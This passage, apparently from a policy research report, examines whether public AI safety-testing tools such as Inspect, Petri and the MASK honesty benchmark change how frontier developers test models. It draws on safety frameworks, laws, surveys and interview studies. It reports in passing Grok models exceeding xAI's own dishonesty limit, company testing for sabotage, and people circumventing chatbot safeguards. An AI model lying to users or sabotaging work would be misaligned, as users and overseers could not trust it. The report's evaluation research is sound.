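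xAI no longer has a commitment that outsiders can check. In the Grok 4.6 card, the company reports that the model is below its framework's "safety thresholds" for knowledge that could help make weapons, but the framework it cites contains no numerical thresholds. xAI may have them internally, since it refers to risk tiers for each category, but readers cannot tell whether Grok 4.6's 90% on WMDP's biology questions was close to the threshold.

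### Other developers' frameworks

Twenty companies have agreed to publish safety frameworks under commitments that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and METR counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. Most of these frameworks set thresholds by what a model could do. In their 2025 frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked questions such as whether a model could substantially help people make a biological weapon. They described kinds of test that could help answer these questions, but did not tie a release to a score on a public benchmark. Meta similarly used the WMDP benchmark as evidence when it rated Muse Spark, without setting a cut-off score.

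All four therefore rank below xAI's 2025 frameworks on the scale above, though this doesn't mean they test less. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in summer 2026, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh overall. Developers also have good reasons to avoid a fixed benchmark score, because models improve quickly and a multiple-choice test is a poor substitute for evidence that someone could build a weapon. Without one, however, outsiders can't predict what result would stop a release, and tool makers can't tell whether their tool would be part of the decision.

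The most detailed study of these documents is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That made 780 judgments, each with a score, supporting quotations and reasons. The criteria fall into four groups:

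| Group | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice on each criterion from any of the twelve companies would score 54%, so companies could score much higher using existing practices. The gap between actual scores and this combined score is smallest for analysing and evaluating risks, the group of criteria that includes thresholds. The best practices there reach only 39%, so a company can't fix its thresholds just by copying its rivals.

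Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing thresholds, so that if a measurable indicator of risk reaches a set level, a measurable indicator of protection must reach another. A MASK limit could serve as the risk threshold. Most companies are vaguer. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

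The study also found that some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, as xAI has since done with MASK. Unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has sensibly updated a commitment or backed away from it.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, which the researchers caution may not match practice. They also note that they checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that scoring is partly subjective. Under such a method, xAI could earn credit for a precise limit even though it had released a model at 71.9%.

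### What laws and official guidance require

EU and California law both refer to safety frameworks, but neither requires developers to use a particular tool. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The code lists kinds of evaluation, including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

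xAI's June 2026 framework follows that list almost word for word, and credits the code for its four categories of risk. The likeliest explanation for the missing benchmark names is that someone rewrote the document to match the code, which has no such names to copy. If so, regulation made xAI's framework less specific about tools, even if it made the testing behind it more thorough.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It doesn't prescribe any benchmark or software. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

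Such a law gives developers a reason to avoid numbers. A company that promises a dishonesty rate below 50% and releases a model at 72% has plainly broken its promise, but if it had promised only "acceptable" risk, it could almost always argue that it had kept its word. This doesn't seem to have been enough to make xAI drop MASK, at least at first, because xAI kept the limit in the December 2025 version of its framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and published two days before the law took effect. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks, so the justification for the June revision would be the first place to look for xAI's reasons.

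A legal duty to test can increase the use of a tool, because developers need some way to comply and a free tool is convenient. But they can also comply with private tests, so the law alone is not evidence that they adopted the tool. The British government wrote Inspect and gives it away, but has no law requiring AI companies to use it.

NIST, the American standards agency, asks organisations in its AI Risk Management Framework to document the test sets, metrics and tools they use, but doesn't recommend any. xAI cites this guidance in its June framework. A company that followed the NIST guidance closely would have a record of the software it used, but the guidance is voluntary and NIST doesn't ask companies to publish the record.

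## Interviews, surveys and staff accounts

Companies rarely publish what software they test with or records of the meetings where they discuss the results, so outsiders often have to ask the people involved. Staff can say what the team used before a tool came out, what it would have used otherwise, who decided to use the tool, and whether a result changed anything. System cards, package records and safety frameworks almost never contain this information, and without it outsiders cannot easily tell whether a team changed its practice or only its software.

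Staff can also explain gaps in the public record. In 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had not tested its GPT-5.5 model because METR was short of capacity and prioritizing a longer joint project with OpenAI. METR had tested OpenAI's o3 model the year before, so someone comparing the two models' documentation could easily have concluded that OpenAI had dropped an outside test.

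### Apollo Research's switch to Inspect

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains in unusual detail why an organisation changed its testing software. Apollo had spent about a year developing a small framework for its own needs and had run tens of thousands of samples on it. A three-month trial then led it to build all its new tests on Inspect instead.

Several of Apollo's reasons were about working with other organisations. Its partners used different software, and converting its tests for them had been "quite painful". Apollo hoped a common framework would let teams exchange tests and compare code. It also wanted to stop duplicating other teams' engineering work. Inspect had extra features, including web browsing tools, although Apollo didn't need all of them yet.

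Apollo also named four costs:

- Less control: Apollo had designed its own software around type safety, which means catching mismatched kinds of data early, and Inspect's developers had not. In the worst case, Apollo thought, differences like this could seriously slow its work.
- A less specific fit: software that serves everyone is more complex than software for one team, and can take longer to debug.
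- Slower new features: Inspect's developers might have other priorities.
- Migration: moving the old tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

The trial made Apollo less worried about depending on outsiders, because Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. A team that got slower answers might reasonably have kept its own software, and it could have continued testing just as thoroughly without being counted as an Inspect user.

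Apollo doesn't say outright what it would have done without Inspect, but the alternative it weighed was keeping its own framework. It would probably have run much the same tests on that framework, so Inspect was mainly a substitute, at least at first. At the end of the trial, Apollo predicted that the switch would help it build better tests faster. That could change its practice if it led Apollo to test for more things or test more often. But Apollo doesn't name any test that only Inspect made possible, or any result that changed a decision. A follow-up interview could ask how many tests Apollo built in the year before the switch and the year after, and which of the later ones it would have skipped without Inspect.

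Apollo also had reasons to speak well of Inspect in public. It expected to benefit more if other organisations switched too, which it encouraged them to do, and it now relied on Inspect's developers for future features. But it was frank about the downsides of switching, which makes its account more credible than a simple endorsement.

Apollo's case doesn't carry over easily to frontier developers. Apollo tests models for other companies, so it gains a lot from exchanging tests with them. A frontier developer that keeps most of its tests private would gain less, and may have more in-house software to replace and more engineers to maintain it. Frontier developers could still benefit indirectly. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named Apollo as an outside tester. If Apollo kept to its plan, it has probably used Inspect to test all three companies'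 models, whatever software their own staff use.

### What practitioners say about published tools

Researchers have been asking similar questions for years about fairness toolkits, which are software packages for finding and reducing bias in machine-learning systems. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked industry practitioners to think aloud while they worked with the toolkits, then used an anonymous survey to check how general the findings were. They concluded that toolkit designers should do more to help people apply the software to their own situation and discuss fairness with colleagues.

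In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) cite that study and five others from 2019 to 2024 as evidence that practitioners often struggle to use what researchers make for them. They interviewed 12 people who test systems built on language models for harms such as stereotyping. Half worked at big technology companies. The participants knew of many public tools and test sets, but no more than two of them used any given one.

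All 12 had rejected at least one public tool because it was not specific enough to their needs, and many had built their own from private data. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model may have trained on the answers. One of the others said the team didn't have time to find a suitable tool, so it usually made its own. Another worked at a company that wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, and it was unclear how to get those from a large benchmark.

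One participant's company sometimes made its own version of a dataset that it was not allowed to use. In such cases, a published dataset influences what a company tests even though the company never runs it. The public records would not show this influence, and an interviewer who asked only "Do you use this tool?" would also miss it.

People who build products on other companies' models describe similar problems. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 of them in 2025, in fields from healthcare to law. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out the system and judging whether the answers felt right. Some consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but nobody ran a broad benchmark suite on the finished product, and one participant called such suites "bordering on useless". These suites measure general ability rather than safety, but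 Harvey and colleagues heard the same complaint about poor fit with the product.

The title of that study refers to teams that collect test results but can't turn them into improvements. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, for example, the team may not know whether to blame the prompt, the model or the software that looks up documents. Such a team could run a safety tool on every release and never reach consequential use, even if it wanted to. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had therefore given low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix.

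Raising developers' awareness of AI failures may not improve their precautions much. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on existing models and surveyed 86 more. Most were well aware of possible failures such as data leaks and biased output, but their precautions were often inadequate, particularly when choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of clear guidance and policy.

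Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closest to the subject of safety tools in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They interviewed 22 people who work with datasets of red-teaming prompts, 12 of whom had created such datasets and 10 of whom had reused existing ones. Nineteen worked on single prompts rather than longer conversations. Participants' reasons for starting included checking models against the EU's AI Act, entering a competition and seeing people on Reddit get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Questions about the datasets alone would not have revealed these motives. However, 15 participants were PhD students and one was in high school, so the study shows more about how people make and reuse test sets than about what AI companies do with them.

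### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

Frontier developers' staff are hard to interview, but some companies answer written questions. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey in April 2026 and published the answers in July. One question was whether the company had commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release:

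| Company | Answer | Testers it named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The American and British governments' testing bodies, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others |
| Anthropic | Yes | The British AI Security Institute, for hacking |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Meta | Yes | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio and others |
| Z.ai | No | None |
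| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not respond | None |

Four of the five companies that answered (80%) said yes. The share among all nine could be from 44%, if none of the four that didn't answer commissioned such testing, to 89%, if all of them did.

The companies that do not respond also change from one survey to the next. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Meta was the only one of five American companies not to respond. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not, so there are no survey answers from xAI for the period when it substantially changed its framework and model cards.

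The survey can reveal changes in practice that don't appear in other documents. OpenAI said outside testers finished their safety tests only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. It gave the same answer in the previous edition, so by its own account, this part of its practice had not changed.

But the institute didn't ask which software or test sets the companies use. A company could have replaced all its testing software between two editions without changing any of its answers. Asking what software ran the tests and what it replaced would make the survey far more useful for judging safety tools.

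The multiple-choice answers also need to be checked against the written explanations. In summer 2025, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, chose "yes" for outside testing before release, but wrote only that it intended to share its model with testers, whom it preferred not to name. In 2026, Google DeepMind chose an answer meaning that it had changed its model after the final safety tests and had described all the changes in the model's documentation. But it wrote in its explanation that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. It added that fuller reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, give more detail.

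The same Google DeepMind answer, including its references to Gemini, also appears under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake. OpenAI's actual answer to that question is therefore unknown, but a researcher who counted only the selected options would still record an answer for OpenAI. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

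### Refusals and biased answers

Harvey and colleagues found that potential participants often declined because of confidentiality agreements, and some who did take part refused to answer particular questions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release. The institute asked companies to leave out anything confidential, because it planned to publish their answers.

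Recruitment figures show how few people agree to take part:

| Group approached | Approached | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners who measure representational harms, by cold email | 73 | 1 | 1% |
| Developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 667 | 13 | 2% |
| People who work with red-teaming datasets, in industry | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| People who work with red-teaming datasets, outside industry or in mixed teams | 60 | 19 | 32% |
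| AI companies, Future of Life Institute survey | 9 | 5 | 56% |

Researchers usually find the remaining participants through people they know. Harvey and colleagues found their other 11 participants through professional networks, social media and referrals. Five of the 16 developers whose interviews Gao and colleagues analysed came from the researchers' own contacts. Recruiting through an online panel is easier but brings in people who don't qualify. Gao and colleagues recruited 130 people for their survey and discarded 44, mostly for lack of experience or for doubtful descriptions of their projects.

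Even a modest difference in willingness to talk can badly distort a result. Suppose 60 of 200 teams (30%) use a tool. If 20% of users and 5% of non-users agree to an interview, the researcher will speak to 12 users and 7 non-users and may report that 63% of teams use it. The bias can also go the other way. Harvey and colleagues suspect that their participants were unusually likely to have had trouble with public tools, so they decline to estimate how common such trouble is.

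Companies that answer surveys may also differ from those that don't. In the institute's 2026 index, the five companies that responded averaged 1.83 on a scale where an A is 4.0, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. This comparison is partly circular, because the index grades companies partly on whether they answer the survey, and the answers give reviewers more evidence to credit. Still, it would be risky to assume that nonrespondents test as much as the others.

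Interviewees may also misremember, especially when asked what they would have done without the tool. A team that has used a tool for a year may remember the choice as more deliberate than it was, or forget that it was about to build something similar. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to reduce "idealized recall" by reading participants' published papers and datasets beforehand and basing their questions on them. This is harder with company staff, whose work is mostly unpublished, but interviewers can use a system card in the same way.

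People may also want to seem responsible, and companies that answer the institute's survey know that a panel will grade them. This is less likely to distort answers to questions about specific actions, such as "Which tests did you run in the week before launch?", than answers to questions about attitudes, because a question like "Do you take misuse seriously?" has only one acceptable answer.

Interviewers can have an interest in the result too, particularly if they built the tool. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, tested their own software, which drafts the risk section of a model card. In a study with 50 developers, 74% preferred its report to an ordinary model card. The developers were comparing two documents for a task the researchers had set, so their preference doesn't show they would use the software at work. Participants may also be reluctant to criticise a tool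 in front of its maker. If the AI Security Institute, which makes Inspect, interviewed Apollo about it, Apollo would be judging the work of people whose help it needs.

Interviewers can lead participants even when they didn't build the tool being studied. Harvey and colleagues asked participants about seven qualities of a good measurement tool, chosen partly from their own experience of measurement work. They report that participants named no other qualities as reasons for choosing a tool. The list may well have been complete, but being given a list may also have kept participants from thinking of other qualities.

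### A short interview guide

Harvey and colleagues' published guide is a good starting point. They asked participants to walk through one example from start to finish, then asked where each tool came from, why the team had built its own (if it had), and what the team did after seeing the results. A version for safety tools could cover one recent model release in about an hour.

Before the interview, the researcher should read the model's system card and the card for the previous model. The invitation should describe the subject as safety testing in general and not name the tool, since otherwise people who like the tool may be more willing to reply. The questions could be:

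1. What was your part in testing this model before its release?
2. Which safety tests did your team run, in order, and when did it run each one?
3. What software or test set did you use for each? Did you use it as published, modify it or build it yourselves?
4. What did you use for the same purpose on the previous model?
5. Who decided to run this test, and what prompted the decision?
6. Who saw the result, and what did they do next? Did anyone change the model, its safeguards or the launch date?
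7. Could you show me a document from the time, such as a test plan, a dated log or the notes of a release meeting? Parts of it can be blacked out.
8. If this tool had not existed, what would you have done for this release?

If the participant hasn't mentioned the tool by the end of the third question, the interviewer can ask about it by name and note that they needed prompting. If the team knows the tool but doesn't use it, the interviewer can also ask whether anyone copied an idea from it.

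The counterfactual question, what the developer would have done without the tool, comes last because it is the easiest to answer with a guess. By then the participant has described the previous model's tests and the reason for the decision, so a conflicting answer will stand out. Asking it first would also reveal that the interviewer hopes to credit the tool, and a participant might credit it just to be polite.

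If a participant says that the team would have run the same tests on its old software without the tool, the tool was a substitute, as Inspect mostly was for Apollo. If the team would have run them six months later, the tool changed the timing. If the team would have run no tests, the tool may have added one, but the interviewer should ask whether a new law, a customer or a rival's results would have led the team to add it anyway. "I don't know" is also a useful answer, and the interviewer shouldn't press for a better one.

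Where possible, the researcher should separately interview both an engineer who ran the tests and someone who took part in the release decision at each company. The engineer may know which version of Petri the team used but not whether anyone read the results, while the second person may remember the debate about the launch but never have heard of Petri. The researcher should also list every company that refused to take part and any reason it gave, so readers can see which developers the findings leave out.

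## Why changes in practice are hard to credit to a tool

A researcher with full access to a company's test logs and staff might find that the company began testing for sabotage a month after a tool came out, but still couldn't tell whether it would have done so without the tool.

### The effect and the missing half of it

A tool's effect on a developer is the difference between two versions of that developer's practice:

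effect = practice with the tool − practice without it

Suppose a company ran two sabotage tests last year. This year it adopted a newly released auditing tool and ran six. If a new law would have led the company to run five without the tool, the tool's effect is one additional test.

Suppose a company ran six tests in a year when it had the tool, and would have run five without it. A researcher can't observe the second number, because the year without the tool never happened. The company's own staff can't observe it either, so even an honest answer about what they would have done is an estimate.

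Researchers therefore substitute something they can observe, usually the same company's practice before the release or the practice of a company that doesn't use the tool. Suppose a second company, without the tool, ran three sabotage tests this year:

| Compared with | Calculation | Answer | What the answer includes besides the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same company this year without the tool (unobservable) | 6 − 5 | 1 | Nothing |
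| The same company last year | 6 − 2 | 4 | Three tests that the law would have added anyway |
| The company without the tool | 6 − 3 | 3 | Two tests by which the first company would have been ahead anyway |

All the counts are correct, but both of the feasible comparisons greatly overstate the effect. The extra tests in the last column come from confounds, which are other causes that could produce the same change. How a confound distorts the estimate depends partly on the comparison:

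| Confound | Compared with the year before | Compared with non-users |
|---|---|---|
| The practice came before the tool | Too high, if the earlier practice was private | Too high |
| The developer would have built its own | Too high | Too high |
| Developers inclined to test adopt first | Little bias, unless they were also improving faster | Usually too high |
| Laws, commitments, incidents, more capable models | Usually too high | Little bias, if they affect both groups equally |
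| Staff carry methods between employers | Too high, if a new hire brought the practice | Too low, if non-users pick up the tool's methods |
| Developers adopt the tool for reputation | Too high, if use counts as a changed decision | The same |

### Practice that came before the tool

Companies often release software that they already use. A researcher who dates the practice from the release will credit the tool with something older.

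When OpenAI released its guard model in October 2025, it was already using the internal version, Safety Reasoner, to check the output of its image generator and its video model, Sora 2, as they produced it. Safety Reasoner was also among the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Someone who first heard of the method from the release could easily think OpenAI had just started using it. Anthropic likewise used automated audits before it released Petri.

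OpenAI had little reason even to change its software. In a test that required classifying content correctly under several policies at once, its internal tool succeeded 52.2% of the time and the larger of the two released models 46.3%, according to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Whether OpenAI counts as a user of the released tool therefore depends on whether the researcher is counting use of the method or use of the package.

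This bias matters most for new tools with few users. If three frontier developers use a tool and one of them made it, leaving out the maker removes a third of the count. For a tool with 30 users, it removes about 3%.

### Developers that would have built their own

A free tool may replace something the developer would otherwise have written or bought. The developer uses the tool but would have run much the same tests without it, as Apollo Research probably would have without Inspect. An estimate of the tool's effect that leaves out the substitute is too high by whatever the substitute would have achieved.

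A large developer can build the tools it needs, as OpenAI did with Safety Reasoner. OpenAI couldn't have downloaded an equivalent at the time, if Vinay Rao is right that the guard model was the first open reasoning model designed to let organisations supply their own definitions of harm. Rao is at ROOST, which helped prepare the release. A small company probably couldn't have built its own, so the release may have had no effect on the largest developers and a considerable effect on others.

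The size of the effect also depends on the next-best option. OpenAI's test included two models that a developer could have given the same policies:

| What the developer would have used instead | Its accuracy | Gain from the larger guard model (46.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, a commercial model | 43.2% | 3.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, the open model that OpenAI adapted to make the guard model | 32.5% | 13.8 points |

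A developer willing to send its users' messages to a commercial model would have gained little accuracy, while one that had to keep them on its own computers would have gained more than four times as much. These figures come from OpenAI's own policies and test data, and they leave out cost, which could matter more than three points of accuracy. But they show that the same tool can affect two developers quite differently even when they use it in the same way.

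A released tool can even have a negative effect. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its guard model. A developer that would have trained such a classifier but used the free model instead might end up with worse protection while adding to the download count.

A tool may also only speed up testing that a developer would have started anyway. If the developer would have needed a year to write its own software, the free tool let it start testing a year earlier. A researcher who credits the tool with all the testing in the three years since its release would overstate the effect threefold.

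### Developers already inclined to test

The first developers to adopt a safety tool are often those who already cared about testing. They would have tested more than others even without it, so comparing them with non-users overstates the tool's effect.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has an unusually clear example, though it concerns transparency reports rather than safety tools. Seven of the 13 companies it scored wrote their own reports for the index and averaged 54 points out of 100. The index's researchers wrote the reports for the other six, mostly from public information, and those companies averaged 25.

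Some of the 29-point gap between companies that wrote their own reports and those that didn't is probably an effect of the reports, because companies used them to disclose things that outsiders could not have found. But the companies that wrote reports also seem to have been more open to begin with. Of six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable model weights, they met 4.6 on average, and the others met 3.5.

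The early testers of OpenAI's guard model were similarly unrepresentative. They included trust and safety specialists at SafetyKit and Discord, whose job is to deal with harmful content. If their products are safer than average, they were probably safer before the testers tried the model.

Selection can also work the other way. A company with good internal software has the least need for a free tool, so the users may be companies that previously did little testing. A company that went from no sabotage tests to one because of Petri would still look worse than a non-user with ten private tests. Some frontier developers have extensive private software and others have little, so it is hard to know even the direction of the bias without asking what each had before.

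### Laws, incidents and more capable models

Sometimes a single event, such as a new law, leads developers both to test more and to look for a testing tool. Comparing a developer's practice before and after the tool's release then credits the tool with the event's effect. Comparing users with non-users helps only if the event affected both groups equally, which is unlikely if the law applies only to the largest companies.

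New laws and official codes are the best-documented cause of this kind. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* links this to the EU's code of practice, which names manipulation as a systemic risk. If someone had released a manipulation benchmark at about that time and Google had used it, the timing would have made it look as if the benchmark had prompted Google's interest. Changes made to meet public commitments can be wrongly credited to a tool in the same way.

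Incidents can also explain a change in practice. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. If either company now adopted a public benchmark on self-harm, the lawsuits would be a more obvious reason than the benchmark's release.

Rising capability is harder to separate from a tool's effect because it influences both developers and the people who make tools. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Any company with a similar model has good reason to test its hacking ability, as outside researchers do to publish new hacking benchmarks. The benchmarks and the extra testing would then appear together even if neither had influenced the other.

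Common causes can reduce testing as well as increase it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Competition could also lead companies to test less. Suppose a company ran six tests last year and would have cut them to four this year under pressure to launch, but a free tool made testing cheap enough to keep all six. The tool's effect is two tests, but a comparison with the previous year shows no change.

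### Staff who change employers

Engineers who change jobs take their methods with them. If a company hires someone who built audits elsewhere, it may start auditing its models and adopt a public auditing tool in the same month. The tool would then appear to have caused a practice that came with the new employee. A company that doesn't use the tool might also hire someone who knows it well and rebuilds it privately. That company would then test much as the tool's users do, so comparing it with them would understate the tool's effect.

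Some people who design published tests also work for or advise the companies that face them. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the 2025 transparency index, joined Google, which the index scores, in October of that year. The 2025 scores were already final, and Klyman took no further part in the project. Nothing suggests that his job at Google involves the index, but if Google's score rose in a later edition, a researcher would have to ask whether the company had responded to the published criteria or to advice from someone who helped apply them. The same problem came up with MASK, the honesty benchmark, because one of its authors was already advising xAI when the company proposed using it.

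*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditing organisations. This is meant to keep auditors independent, but the recommendation also suggests that such moves are common enough to worry about. Ideas can spread without anyone changing jobs, too. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote that paper, the transparency index and the EU's code of practice. When a company's practice starts to resemble all three, it may be impossible to tell which one influenced it.

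### Tools adopted for reputation

A company may run a well-known test because customers or regulators expect it, without intending to act on the result. Counting that use as a changed decision will overstate the test's effect.

Outsiders can rarely prove a developer's motive, but they can sometimes see that a test has no link to the developer's decisions. The Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a decision about deployment. That fits xAI's record with MASK, where it released two models whose results exceeded its own limit. One of the institute's reviewers also criticised "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives despite marginal differences on the largest risks.

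Concern for reputation may also limit how much companies do. The transparency index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished near the middle. The index's researchers suspect that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. If they're right, a major company might adopt enough familiar safety tools to look respectable and then stop.

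Even a test that a company runs for show can change its practice in the sense used here, because the company didn't test for that before. But a bad result doesn't change what the company does next. A researcher should report whether the company runs the test separately from how it responds to bad results, since a funder who hoped the tool would stop dangerous releases will care mainly about the response.

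### Changes in disclosure

Counts of tools in system cards have a further problem, because they depend on what developers publish as well as on what they do. If nobody names a tool without using it, then:

share of developers naming the tool = share using it × disclosure rate

Suppose 40% of developers use a tool throughout, and the disclosure rate rises from 25% to 75%. The share naming the tool triples, from 10% to 30%, without a single new user. The opposite can happen as well, with growing use hidden by falling disclosure:

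| | Share using the tool | Disclosure rate | Share naming the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rises, before | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Disclosure rises, after | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Use rises and disclosure falls, before | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Use rises and disclosure falls, after | 60% | 40% | 24% |

Disclosure of how companies protect their models from theft can rise quickly. Sixteen companies had made security commitments to the Biden administration, and earlier research found that 11 of them had published nothing about their commitment to prevent model theft by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures. The index attributes the better result to some companies disclosing new information for it. The two lists of companies differ, but a reader who took disclosure as a measure of security would think that the share of companies protecting their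 models had doubled, from 31% to 62%, when many of them may have had the same protections all along.

The index's headline result, by contrast, was a fall in the average score from 58 to 40.69. The 2025 edition was also the first to change the criteria. Both *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and its successor use 100 indicators, but in the 2025 edition 55 were new, 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging older ones, and only nine were unchanged. Some of the revised indicators became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, whereas it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

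The companies changed too. Their individual scores make it possible to split the fall into three parts:

| Group | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | About 55 | About −3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 | −5 to −6 |
| All 13 companies in 2025, including four new ones | 41 | −8 to −9 |

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from scoring different companies. The four newly scored companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22 points.

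The remaining drop of five or six points also needs careful interpretation. Mistral fell by 37 points, while the other eight companies fell by only one or two on average. Mistral's 2024 flagship model had open weights, but its 2025 flagship did not. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024, whereas the index's researchers wrote the 2025 one. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16.

The 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much disclosure declined, but disclosure probably did get worse. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

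Readers of later summaries could easily miss the change in criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions it just before giving the two averages. The overview of the responsible-AI chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states only that transparency declined in 2025.

If developers disclose less about their testing, counts of tool mentions will fall even if use stays the same, and real growth will look smaller than it is. A rise in mentions while disclosure is falling is therefore better evidence of growing use than the same rise while companies are becoming more open. But the transparency index doesn't give the disclosure rate needed to correct the counts, because none of its 100 indicators covers which testing software a company uses. The closest indicator is whether outsiders could reproduce the company's risk tests from published code and prompts, which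 only IBM met.

Legal requirements don't necessarily increase disclosure immediately. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so as of March 2026, although several much smaller developers had. Penalties under the Act were not due to begin until August 2026. A researcher who assumed that disclosure rose as soon as the requirement took effect would have misread any count from the months in between.

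The disclosure rate can also depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Suppose ten developers run a test. Five get good results and all publish them, while five get bad results and only one publishes. The disclosure rate is 60%, and five of the six published results are good, even though only half of all the results were. The four unpublished results are also among those most likely to have changed a decision, so the public record could understate the tool's effect where it was largest.

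### Influence without a mention

Another reason counts can understate a tool's effect is that the tool can influence developers that never use or name it. A company might read about a test and write a private version, or a public benchmark might persuade a whole industry that a certain risk needs testing. Readers could not have identified xAI's audit of Grok 4.20 as an effect of Petri if xAI had left one phrase out of the card.

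The transparency index seems to have had this kind of influence. After the 2024 edition, its researchers reported that companies had developed internal processes for answering it. In 2025 they gave companies sample disclosures for the first time, and IBM copied the format of the samples in almost all of its answers. Lawmakers also drew on the first edition for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements. A search of system cards for the index's name would find none of this. Some caution is warranted because the researchers are describing their own influence, but the copied format is visible in IBM's published report.

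A safety tool could also affect non-users through the law. If a free tool is clearly better than what came before, a company that keeps using its own software may have to improve it to meet the EU's requirement for state-of-the-art testing.

Influence of this kind makes a comparison between users and non-users understate the tool's effect. Suppose every developer ran two tests before a tool came out and would have kept running two without it. After the release, users run six, and non-users copy the idea and run five. The tool added four tests per user and three per non-user, but comparing the two groups gives an effect of one.

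Developers' silence about a tool is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect. If five developers used it and each independently had a 25% chance of saying so, there would be a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that none of them mentioned it. But a toolmaker could use the same argument to defend any tool, including one that nobody has used. A claim that a tool had an effect deserves more weight when specific evidence supports it, such as a copied format, a reused test scenario or a dated account from the developer's staff.

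## Study designs that could isolate a tool's effect

The most direct way to learn what developers would have done without a tool is to give it to some, withhold it from others and compare the groups. Published experiments of this kind are rare. One of the closest concerns documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### An experiment with model cards

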